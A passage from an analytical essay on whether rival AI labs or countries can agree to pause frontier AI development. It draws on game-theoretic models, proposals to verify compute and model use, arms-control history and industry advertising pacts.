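Extreme danger can remove the deterrent against cheating. In the baseline, a country that discovers a breach restarts its programme because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. Gan also tests a riskier scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. In that scenario the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the follower can cheat without fearing a response, and monitoring is useless. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough that the leader's threat to join it becomes believable, but cooperation then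 lasts only until month 10.4.

### Rivals that are alike

Labs A and B were more willing to sign an agreement when they were evenly matched, but an even match also gives each lab less time to catch the other cheating.

Gan's follower needs a year to catch up partly because its own research is weak. If it had as much computing power as the leader and were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from secret use would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and an agreement could start only if monitoring were cheaper than in the baseline, for example at half the price.

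If the countries are also equal in capability, one that cheats is ahead from the first day. The response window then depends on how large a lead is needed to decide the contest. If six months' progress is enough, agreement is impossible because the window is shorter than the critical 6.89 months. If twelve months' progress is needed, Gan finds that an agreement can last until month 12.4. It can't last longer because computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later needs less time to make the same progress. After a year of pausing, it needs only about seven months. If the cost of racing is only 0.2, equal rivals can't agree even when a decisive lead takes 18 months to build.

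This seems to conflict with the two-lab model only because "matched" has two meanings. In that model, the stronger lab refuses a limit if it would gain too much when both labs use the capability. The counterpart in Gan's model is the share of control that each country would get from an open race. If the leader would win 55 percent, the follower gains less from a pause and more from a breakout, and cooperation ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. If the leader would win 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9. When countries have equal response windows, agreement is easiest if the stakes are evenly split.

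Two labs are in the best position to restrict each other if a race would leave their market shares unchanged and a secret breach would take a long time to become decisive. Equal strength makes the first condition more likely but the second less likely, so two equally strong labs can both sincerely want an agreement and still be unable to rely on one.

### From countries to labs

A sixty-day wait is much less vulnerable to secret breaches than a three-year pause. In the model, a breach is dangerous only until the other side finds it and responds, or the pause ends. If it takes a year to build a decisive lead, a lab can't build one by cheating for sixty days. The lab can still gain something, but if its rival learns of the breach before the next model comes out, the rival can retaliate then.

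Courts can also fine labs that break an agreement, whereas countries mostly have no court above them. Suppose racing costs 0.2 and a lab caught cheating in time for its rival to respond must also pay a fine of 2. The critical window then falls from 26.8 months to 11.1, so an agreement that was impossible can begin. That fine is more than twice what a lab gains from the agreement, but a court can also fine a lab whose breach is discovered too late for the rival to respond, which would strengthen the deterrent.

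The dates in the model are not forecasts, and Gan had no evidence to guide the values chosen for survival and control. Findings in the model are always true and public, whereas real inspectors would raise false alarms and labs would dispute them. The countries decide only once, although repeated renewal could make cooperation easier. The burden of monitoring in the model excludes the security risk of letting a rival look inside. Even when an agreement is possible, both countries racing remains a stable outcome.

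The model's assumption that being overtaken is a decisive loss is also debatable. When Gan simulates a follower that cheats from the first day against a leader that waits the full 36 months, the leader loses its lead but restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. A breakout is therefore decisive only if it brings an advantage the follower can use while it is briefly ahead. For labs, that might be an early product release or customers won for good, and neither is obviously decisive.

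These objections change the dates much more than they change the effect of low racing costs. That effect holds as long as racing secretly costs a lab about as much as racing openly.

### Counting chips

How hard it is to detect a violation depends on what inspectors are looking for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. It proposes that the United States and China lead a halt that could last for decades. Its checks begin with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones.

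Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared and inspectors could visit. The draft would also ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve any training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape declaration would be too slow for a training run above the 10²⁴ limit.

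This works better for larger clusters. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 such chips is easy to find, and probably also one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to print them. The draft would also let the parties cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could build up hardware for a quick breakout. In Gan's model, such a cap would make the response window shrink more slowly.

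### Telling training from other work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. The draft allows cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power and heat, and reruns of declared work to check that the results match. If none of this gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference (running a finished model).

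Training also leaves a trace in a building's electricity use, because the chips work in sync and their power draw follows the rhythm of the training steps. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a way to spot that rhythm in simulated data. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, they caught at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator had declared as inference, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide the training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day they still caught at least 87 percent of such runs.

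In small-scale training, an operator who used this trick also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model. That would help an agreement even if the meter sometimes failed, because it makes racing in secret more expensive without raising the cost of honest work. The temptation to cheat would fall, while the gain from restriction would stay the same. A real data centre that runs many different jobs at once may be harder to monitor than the simulation.

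Inspectors also need to know that the operator has declared all of its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats this as a separate task from checking that declared work follows the rules. It proposes monitoring the link between a whole cluster and the outside world instead of putting a monitor on every chip.

### Checking how a lab uses a model it already has

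A power meter would probably not reveal that lab A was using its new model for research during the sixty-day wait. Answering a customer and writing code for a researcher are both inference and can run on the same chips. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether someone is using an existing one for forbidden research. This is one reason they want to stop training before models can do such research well.

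Their design assumes that this point has not yet come. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. METR's later conclusion about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress makes that judgment hard to maintain. An agreement signed now would have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which they warn would be more invasive.

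In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how inspectors might detect secret use. A lab could run an automated filter over everything its models read and write and flag any AI research. Many companies already use such filters to catch other forbidden uses, so adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to an outsider that the filter covers every chip and that nobody has disguised the work would be hard. Inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to cover nearly every chip.

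Small experiments are just as hard to detect. Scher cites research that traced the new algorithms used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them had taken less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, so a lab has to try them at scale before relying on them. Inspectors could therefore look for the results of secret research, rather than the research itself, by examining the code of large training runs for methods that nobody had used before. This approach would suit a long ban better than a sixty-day wait, after which a lab may legitimately have new methods.

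Hardware can help with the narrower question of which model produced a given output. Some chips have a sealed area that can certify the program running inside it. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates such certificates as feasible in the near term and estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. The main commercial services did not yet offer them to their users.

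Whether a certificate would be enough depends on what the agreement forbids. If labs A and B promised not to run their new models for sixty days, inspectors would only need to know which models had been running. Anthropic's 14-day rule forbids only research aimed at improving future models, so inspectors would also have to know the purpose of each use. A ban on all use is easier to check, but the labs would give up more, and it would block the safety testing that the wait is meant for unless they did that testing on separate, supervised machines. Banning only some uses makes monitoring more expensive, and in Gan's baseline, doubling the monitoring price is enough to prevent any agreement, even when racing is costly.

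Without good monitoring, a lab has to trust its rival's word. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why such a promise is hard to believe when the capability already exists. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Even an aggressive government would have to lose more by breaking the promise than it could gain, and the possible gain grows with the capability. The people in charge, or their intentions, may also change. Patell and Guest therefore consider steps that would make the feared use difficult or impossible. Lab A might do something similar by leaving the only copy of its new model with a third party until the sixty days are over.

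### What the draft agreement takes for granted

The draft works only while powerful AI needs a lot of hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. To prevent this, the draft also bans research into more efficient training, so inspectors have to watch people as well as machines. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, by the draft's estimate, so inspectors could feasibly interview many of them. They could not follow all of the tens of millions of people who have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

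The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose also relies on the powers of governments. The parties would use their intelligence services, offer asylum to whistleblowers and open suspected sites to inspectors within 24 hours. But such an inspection needs the consent of every member of the executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement did not exist when they wrote their proposal.

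Two labs have no spies or search warrants, but their task is smaller than a treaty inspector's. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a treaty, whereas lab A already knows that lab B exists and roughly what it does. B's employees would probably notice a serious breach, and a reward could encourage them to report it. Scher points to the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A scheme like this would be much cheaper than inspecting chips, and it could expose internal use as well as secret training. It will become less effective as AI does more of the research, because fewer employees will need to know what a lab's models are working on.

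## What arms-control treaties show

In 1961, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that serves one of three aims: making war less likely, limiting "its scope and violence if it occurs", or reducing the political and economic costs of preparing for it (quoted in Egel and Vaynman, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, 2021).

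The first two aims correspond to the shared harm h, which falls if war becomes less likely or less destructive. The third corresponds to the use cost c, but a treaty that stops battleship construction also saves what would be development cost for a lab, because most of a battleship's cost is in building it.

Sometimes a treaty can serve one of these aims only at the expense of the other. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes the Cold War theory that missile defences were dangerous because they threatened a rival's ability to retaliate, which gave the rival a reason to strike first in a crisis. A country without defences would suffer more in a nuclear war, but on this theory war was less likely.

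A state may also sign an agreement because its terms hold a rival back, a motive that Maurer discusses but Schelling and Halperin do not list. In the two-lab model, market shares usually stayed the same when both labs waited. A lab that could secure terms giving it a larger share would want the agreement even if c and h were both zero, but its rival would then need some other reason to accept.

### Why inspection can reveal too much

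Coe and Vaynman (2019) begin *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* by noting that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 percent of everything it produced. Rivals could save much of that money and keep the same balance of power by agreeing to arm less, but they rarely do so.

In their model, one state can try to build a new weapon while another watches it. Each attempt costs k and may fail. Under an agreement, the watching state rewards the other for holding back. It stops if it learns of an attempt, either by detecting it or because the finished weapon appears. Leaving out the discount for delay, the agreement can hold if

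chance of learning of an attempt × surplus from the agreement ≥ expected gain from an attempt − k

The surplus is what the two states together save by avoiding the build-up. As with c in the two-lab model, a lower k shrinks the surplus and increases the temptation. Suppose an attempt has an expected gain of 2 and costs 1, so the temptation is 1, and the agreement saves 10 in future attempts. The watching state needs a 10 percent chance of learning of an attempt. If attempts cost half as much, the surplus falls to 5 and the temptation rises to 1.5, so the watching state needs a 30 percent chance. At a fifth of the original cost, it needs a 90 percent chance.

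The surplus is larger if the agreement also keeps the watching state from going to war or building up its own forces. Like h, this added surplus can make an agreement worthwhile even when the weapon is cheap.

Coe and Vaynman see the main obstacle to arms control as what inspections reveal, rather than secret cheating. A state can always let inspectors in, and if they could go anywhere at any time, a cheat would gain no head start. Both sides would then be no worse off than if they had never signed, so an agreement would be possible however tempting the weapon was. But inspectors who check a military base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack the base, and the inspecting state may do better to use that knowledge than to keep the agreement.

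Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes an easy target. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, states cannot reach an agreement unless they can monitor each other well enough from outside, with spies or satellites.

Coe and Vaynman treat the expense of inspectors as negligible compared with the cost of arming or war. That is reasonable for battleships and missiles, but restricting a capability with a low use cost may save too little to pay for inspectors, which is why Gan's limits on affordable monitoring matter more for AI labs. Coe and Vaynman's point about partial limits transfers more easily. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons make less difference to a state that already has a hundred. Similarly, labs might find a cap on research computing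 easier to monitor than a complete ban.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three rivalries. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden such work before. Outsiders learned of most of its biological programme only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Only very intrusive inspections would have reassured the United States.

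Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the offices of the security agency responsible for both concealing weapons and protecting Saddam. The United States was then supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. In recordings of his meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

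Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the war. That is hard to know, since the American government also wanted to remove Saddam. The case better supports the narrower point that a party keeping to a limit may still refuse to prove it. The demand also applied to only one side, so there was no joint saving of the kind that two matched labs could share.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Factories could switch quickly from making civilian aircraft to making bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army just as fast. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as Allied officials had done in Germany after the First World War. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how little war material it had. The Admiralty admitted that some stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously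 low level", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

A weak position can therefore make a party as secretive as a strong one. If lab B's new model is disappointing, B may refuse an audit that would reveal this to its investors and customers, even though B badly wants the waiting period.

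The third rivalry provides the best evidence that the design of inspections matters. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, with inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials also came to dislike the idea when they considered having Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants. Critics inside the government called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory.

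The two countries' 1987 treaty required much less. American inspectors at the exit of one Soviet missile factory used an X-ray scanner to measure part of each missile as it left in its container. The measurement distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 and revealed little else about either. The chip certificates that could show which model a lab has been running work on the same principle, revealing only what is needed to check compliance with the agreement.

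The Soviet position also changed for political reasons. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had decided that the generals objected to inspection more to hide disorganisation than to protect the country. It is hard to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the new leadership. But in 1959 the Soviet Union had already accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to lose.

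Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the rivalries, but not how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

### Weapons that look like civilian technology

Inspectors have to see more when a weapon closely resembles something harmless. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine 24 military technologies, looking at how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely armies and businesses use each technology. An inspector might learn more unrelated secrets when a technology is more widely used.

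| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970. States faced the fewest obstacles to agreement. | Warships, aircraft and tanks. States relied on spying or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material and chemical weapons. States could accept intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, and satellites since 1970. States made almost no agreements. |

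Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside this zone because it is isolated. A reactor can serve a bomb programme or a power grid, but inspecting it reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

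When each unit of a technology is cheap, armies and businesses adopt it more widely, so inspections expose more about them. A low use cost can therefore raise the agreement cost K as well as reduce the gain from restriction.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and AI will be part of almost everything. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, because inspectors of AI would probably need to see algorithms and training data that no government or company would want to reveal.

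This argument is probably too pessimistic about limits on training. An inspector can count chips and meter a building's power supply without learning much about a lab's algorithms. The argument is stronger for limits on use, because an inspector would have to know what a model is doing and for whom.

They make two suggestions for such cases. States could restrict behaviour whose effects are visible instead of the capability itself, but they would then discover a breach only after the damage. Alternatively, leading states and companies could agree on standards that make military AI look different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to markets. Labs A and B could adapt the second idea by doing all their AI research on designated machines, separate from those that serve customers. An auditor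 would still have to check that no research took place elsewhere.

### Four cases compared

| | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Offensive cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of the weapon** | Very high | Very high | Low for a small programme | Low for many attacks |
| **Match between the parties** | Unequal, with the ratios written into the treaty | Roughly equal in nuclear strength | Uneven, though both superpowers also had nuclear weapons | Hard to judge, because states hide what they can do |
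| **Visibility** | High | High for silos and large radars | Very low | Very low |
| **Shared danger** | A costly naval race and perhaps war | Nuclear war | Epidemics and the spread of cheap weapons | Disruption, with some risk of escalation |
| **Outcome** | Restrained battleship building until the mid-1930s | Limits that survived some breaches | A ban without inspections, which the Soviet Union violated | Voluntary norms |

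#### Battleships

The Washington treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed Japan six tons for every ten it allowed Britain or the United States. Maurer sees this ratio as an example of two powers using an agreement for advantage. In return, Japan got restrictions on fortified bases in the Pacific, which made a long-distance attack on it harder. The powers in effect adjusted the terms to bring in a weaker party, and labs of unequal strength might do the same.

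Treaties limiting battleships needed no inspectors because shipyards built the ships in the open over several years. Spies and newspapers could report a breach long before the ship was ready to fight. The British Admiralty accepted that small excesses in tonnage would escape notice, but these would not have changed the balance at sea.

However, the treaty left the number of cruisers unlimited, and the navies began competing in those instead. They did not agree to limit cruisers until the London treaty of 1930. If a battleship race would cost each navy 10, and each navy moves 7 of that to cruisers, the agreement saves each navy only 3. Coe and Vaynman find that the powers did spend less on large warships for more than a decade, while other kinds of arming continued. Labs could similarly shift their spending during a waiting period.

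The fixed ratio also became less acceptable to Japan as its ambitions grew. Germany and Japan both cheated on interwar naval limits and later abandoned them. A ratio that suits a country when it signs may hold it back ten years later, and the follower in the two-lab market faces the same problem if it expects to catch up.

#### Missiles and missile defences

In 1964, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers, but the talks failed. Eight years later, the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. The weapons were extremely expensive both times, so their cost cannot explain why only the second attempt succeeded.

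Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, which let the United States drop its demand for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe think changes in the missiles themselves mattered more. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same rockets from similar pads. By 1971, the missiles were in underground silos, and American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The Soviet Union had also roughly caught up with the United States by the early 1970s, whereas a freeze in 1964 would have left it well behind. All three changes made agreement easier, but comparing just two negotiations isn't enough to separate their effects.

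SALT I capped missile launchers because the United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to count each other's silos, but not the missiles inside. Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile, much as navies had turned to cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships.

The later history of these treaties also bears on how labs should respond to cheating. In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union began building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. Egel and Vaynman point out that the United States stayed in the treaty and negotiated new ones before the two countries resolved the dispute in 1989. The ABM Treaty had set up a joint commission to discuss suspected breaches. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build more missile defences.

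In the repeated version of the two-lab game, any breach ends the agreement for good. The threat strongly deters breaches, but a lab that carried it out over a small breach would lose more than it lost from the breach itself. Suppose lab B breaks one waiting period and takes 3 points from lab A, and each future round of waiting is worth 10 points to A. A should demand compensation or closer monitoring before it ends the agreement and gives up those rounds. A can safely be patient only because the breach is small and visible, like a half-built radar. If a lab loses 20 points and finds out a year later, it may be too late to save the agreement.

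#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or possessing a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe regard it as the only exception in the dead zone, and a flawed one. The same microbes and equipment are used in both vaccine research and weapons research.

President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought them unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. In the two-lab model, this corresponds to promising something a lab has largely decided to do anyway, and it also made the United States less worried about how to check Soviet compliance. The Soviet Union took a different view of the weapons' usefulness and ran an enormous secret programme while a party to the convention.

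The discovery of that programme did not lead to inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of it by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which concludes that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 mainly to protect its own biodefence work. Even proof of a dangerous violation did not make the United States willing to open its own laboratories.

This case weakens the idea that a large shared danger is enough. Biological weapons could start an epidemic that harms the country that used them, so h may have been high. But a government may think h is low if it believes it can control the weapon or will never have to use it. The danger also came mainly from use, while the convention had to prevent secret development. A Soviet laboratory could develop weapons for years without starting an epidemic that harmed both sides.

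#### Cyber operations

Offensive cyber operations, such as breaking into a rival's computers to steal or destroy data, come closest to having a low use cost. A successful attack can require years of work by skilled people, but many need only a small team and existing tools. The main use cost of the most advanced attacks may be that the victim finds and fixes the software flaw, so the attacker can't exploit it again.

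Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons. Warships are large and easy to recognise, but an inspector would have great difficulty distinguishing an offensive cyber team from the people who test a country's own defences. Showing the inspector the attack tools would also make them worthless, because a rival that learned how they worked could block them. A country can therefore prove almost nothing about its cyber weapons without giving up the security they provide.

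States have settled for norms. In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The norm is voluntary and covers a visible effect instead of the possession of tools, much as Vaynman and Volpe recommend for the dead zone. This makes it easier to agree on, because nobody has to count tools. But a victim must still prove who attacked it, and there is no agreed penalty even if it does.

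### Are costly weapons easier to limit?

In these four cases, expensive weapons are the more promising candidates for restriction. Two navies that stop building battleships save a great deal of money, which raises the gain from restriction. Each can also see whether the other has stopped, because a project that takes years and thousands of workers is hard to hide. This visibility lowers the agreement cost and lengthens the response window.

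These four cases cannot show whether cost or visibility matters more, because the expensive weapons were also the visible ones. In the case of anti-satellite weapons, high cost did not lead to an agreement without visibility. The superpowers tried to ban these weapons three times in the 1970s and 1980s, and failed each time. Space systems were still expensive, so a ban would have saved money, but any spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify.

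States have also given up weapons that were cheap and easy to make. In 1868, a group of mostly European states renounced small exploding bullets. An ordinary bullet was already enough to put a soldier out of action, so an army that gave up the exploding kind lost almost nothing. The ban needed no inspectors, because using the bullets in battle would leave evidence and a secret stock would bring little advantage.

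The two-lab model gives the same result. If a capability with c = 1 and h = 0 moves only 2 points of the prize instead of 20, the temptation falls from 19 to 1, and the weight each lab must put on the next period falls from 0.95 to 0.50. The gain is still only 1, so the agreement must cost less than 1, as a public promise without inspections might. Agreement is hard when a weapon's use cost is low relative to the advantage it brings.

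The ban on exploding bullets covered a weapon that was cheap but nearly useless. A model that speeds up research may be cheap to run and very useful, so agreements to restrict its use will probably be harder to reach. Labs will find it easiest to renounce the uses that matter least to them, and such a promise is not evidence that they will agree to give up the important ones.

A treaty can also lapse when the weapons it limits are expensive and easy to observe. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, which capped their long-range nuclear weapons, for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The weapons were still expensive, satellites could still count many of them, and the danger of nuclear war remained.

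China's growing arsenal also made a two-country treaty less attractive to Washington. Vaynman and Volpe observed in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider limits until it had caught up with the United States. China is a rising follower, and each of the two leaders would have reason to refuse a treaty that froze their arsenals while China kept building. Egel and Vaynman doubt that three-way talks would be easy either, because a deal that suits two of the countries may be unacceptable to the third.

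Poor relations alone do not rule out an agreement. Egel and Vaynman note that the superpowers negotiated the 1987 missile treaty while relations were tense. Each side must believe that the other also expects to benefit, which is a lower standard than trust. Amodei and Altman would not have to like each other to agree on a waiting period.

### How companies differ from states

When a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to hand over documents, have its staff questioned under oath and make it pay damages, all without the company's consent. A treaty inspector usually has none of these powers. Litigation may take years, so a court would rarely stop a breach during a sixty-day wait, but the prospect of paying damages later still reduces the temptation to break the agreement. Courts can refuse to enforce an agreement between competitors, and they have little power over a lab in another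 country.

Courts could also make inspection safer. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could report only whether a state had complied, but states fear that the inspector will be biased or infiltrated by a rival's spies, as reportedly happened in Iraq. Companies already show confidential accounts to auditors, who risk lawsuits and damage to their reputation if they leak them. Labs A and B could give an auditor access that neither would give the other. But their most valuable secrets may be simple enough to remember, and an auditor might later work for a competitor.

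Losing is usually less final for a company than for a state. A state that falls behind in an arms race may fear invasion, whereas the owners of a failing lab can sell it or invest in something else. Labs should therefore be less afraid than states of being the only one to wait. This may not reassure founders who believe the first lab to build superintelligence will control everything, since they see the stakes as similar to those of a war.

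Staff can leave a lab much more easily than citizens can leave a country. When the Washington treaty stopped battleship construction, American naval designers did not move to Japan to continue their work. AI researchers who dislike a pause can join a lab that has not signed, or found a new one, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI. A lab that waits may therefore lose staff as well as time. But staff can also leave because their lab breaks its promise, and a lab that depends on a few hundred rare specialists has to take that threat seriously.

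Customers have similar power. A lab that agrees to a limit can lose subscribers to a rival, whereas a government that signs a treaty does not lose its taxpayers to one. Subscribers would notice a limit on research use less than a limit on sales, because they see less of a lab's research. That also makes them unlikely to punish a secret breach unless somebody tells them about it.

Investors can go further, because they can own shares in both rivals. In the two-lab model with c = 10 and h = 0, someone who owned all of both labs would have 100 if both waited, 90 if only one used its model and 80 if both did, so they would lose from a breach by either lab. Enemy states have no such common owner. But this pressure also depends on the use cost. At c = 1, the same owner would have 100, 99 or 98, and little reason to intervene.

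## What industry pacts show

Companies in several industries have accepted joint limits on competition that was costing all of them money. Examples include the end of cigarette commercials on American television, American distillers' ban on broadcast advertising, and the Formula One spending cap. A 1974 limit on some genetic experiments saved the participants almost no money. They accepted it because they shared a fear of what the experiments might create.

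### Cigarettes on television

In the 1960s, American cigarette companies spent heavily on television and radio commercials. These mostly won smokers from other brands, so when every company advertised, much of the effect cancelled out. *The Effect of the 1971 Advertising Ban on Behavior* (1999) supports this view, finding that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes but did stimulate competition between the companies before 1971.

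In his dissent in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Skelly Wright wrote that no cigarette company could stop advertising alone, for fear of losing its competitive position. By then the commercials had a drawback beyond their price. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials must also carry a fair number of anti-smoking messages. Each company's commercials therefore led to more messages that put people off every brand.

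In the two-lab model, the price of a campaign corresponds to c and the effect of the anti-smoking messages to h. Suppose that each of two companies spends 10 on a campaign, and that each campaign triggers messages that cost each company 5. If both stopped, each would gain 10 + 2 × 5 = 20, compared with 10 if there were no messages.

In July 1969, Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the country's nine cigarette makers would end all broadcast advertising by September 1970, or by the end of 1969 if the broadcasters agreed. The companies were also under pressure from the Federal Communications Commission, which had proposed a rule against cigarette commercials, and the Federal Trade Commission, which was considering requiring health warnings in advertisements. According to Time's *Tobacco*, both agencies promised to drop their plans if the industry's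 offer worked. Wright put the saving in advertising costs at about $250 million, or roughly $28 million per company.

The cigarette companies asked for protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. They feared that broadcasters would accuse them of collusion and sue for triple damages. The broadcasters had good reason to sue because cigarette commercials brought them about $225 million a year, and their national association intended to fight any exemption.

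Congress instead banned the commercials from the start of 1971, so the companies no longer needed an agreement with each other or the exemption for it. The law also removed the temptation to cheat, because no company could win customers by staying on the air after the others had left, and anyone with a television could have reported a breach. The nine companies differed in size, but each could gain from the ban if it expected about the same market share without commercials as with them.

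The savings did not last. Companies moved their advertising to newspapers and magazines. *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* (Qi, 2013) finds that total advertising spending fell sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years. In Qi's model, industry dynamics, meaning how competing firms' advertising develops over time, account for 74 percent of the rise, and learning accounts for the other 26 percent.

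Even so, the companies may have kept part of the gain. Newspapers and magazines had no duty to carry a reply, so print advertising did not trigger free anti-smoking messages. In the example above, if each company eventually spent the same 10 on print as it had on television, the ban would no longer save it any money on advertising but would still spare it 10 points of shared harm.

Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several measures of competition before and after the ban and concluded that the ban had weakened competition between the companies. He also found a significant rise in industry profits. Studies of tobacco companies' share prices disagree about whether the ban helped the industry. One concluded that it did, and two later ones found no evidence that it had.

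### Liquor off the air

American distillers voluntarily kept their advertising off television for 48 years, starting in 1948. The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* quotes the head of their trade body, the Distilled Spirits Council, as saying that the federal government had never prohibited such advertising. The distillers saved the price of broadcast campaigns but kept competing in other media, and they spent $87.8 million on advertising in the first half of 1996.

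The Distilled Spirits Council has a board that reviews complaints about advertisements and urges companies to change or withdraw any that break the council's code. In its *Semi-Annual Code Report* for the second half of 2005, the council claimed that its members had complied with every board decision over the decades. This is the council's own count, and the code did not stop Seagram from advertising on television.

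Seagram, a large distiller, broke the industry's voluntary ban on TV advertising in small steps. In March 1996 it ran a commercial for Crown Royal whisky during a little-watched equestrian event on cable (Los Angeles Times, *Seagram Bucks Voluntary Ban on TV Advertising With Spot on Cable*, 1996). In June it showed the commercial on a local station in Corpus Christi, Texas. About 100 viewers called the company, with mixed opinions, and Seagram went on to run the commercial in late-evening slots elsewhere (Los Angeles Times, *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*). The rest of the industry responded by ending the ban. Within two years, Seagram had advertised in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets (Los Angeles Times, 1998).

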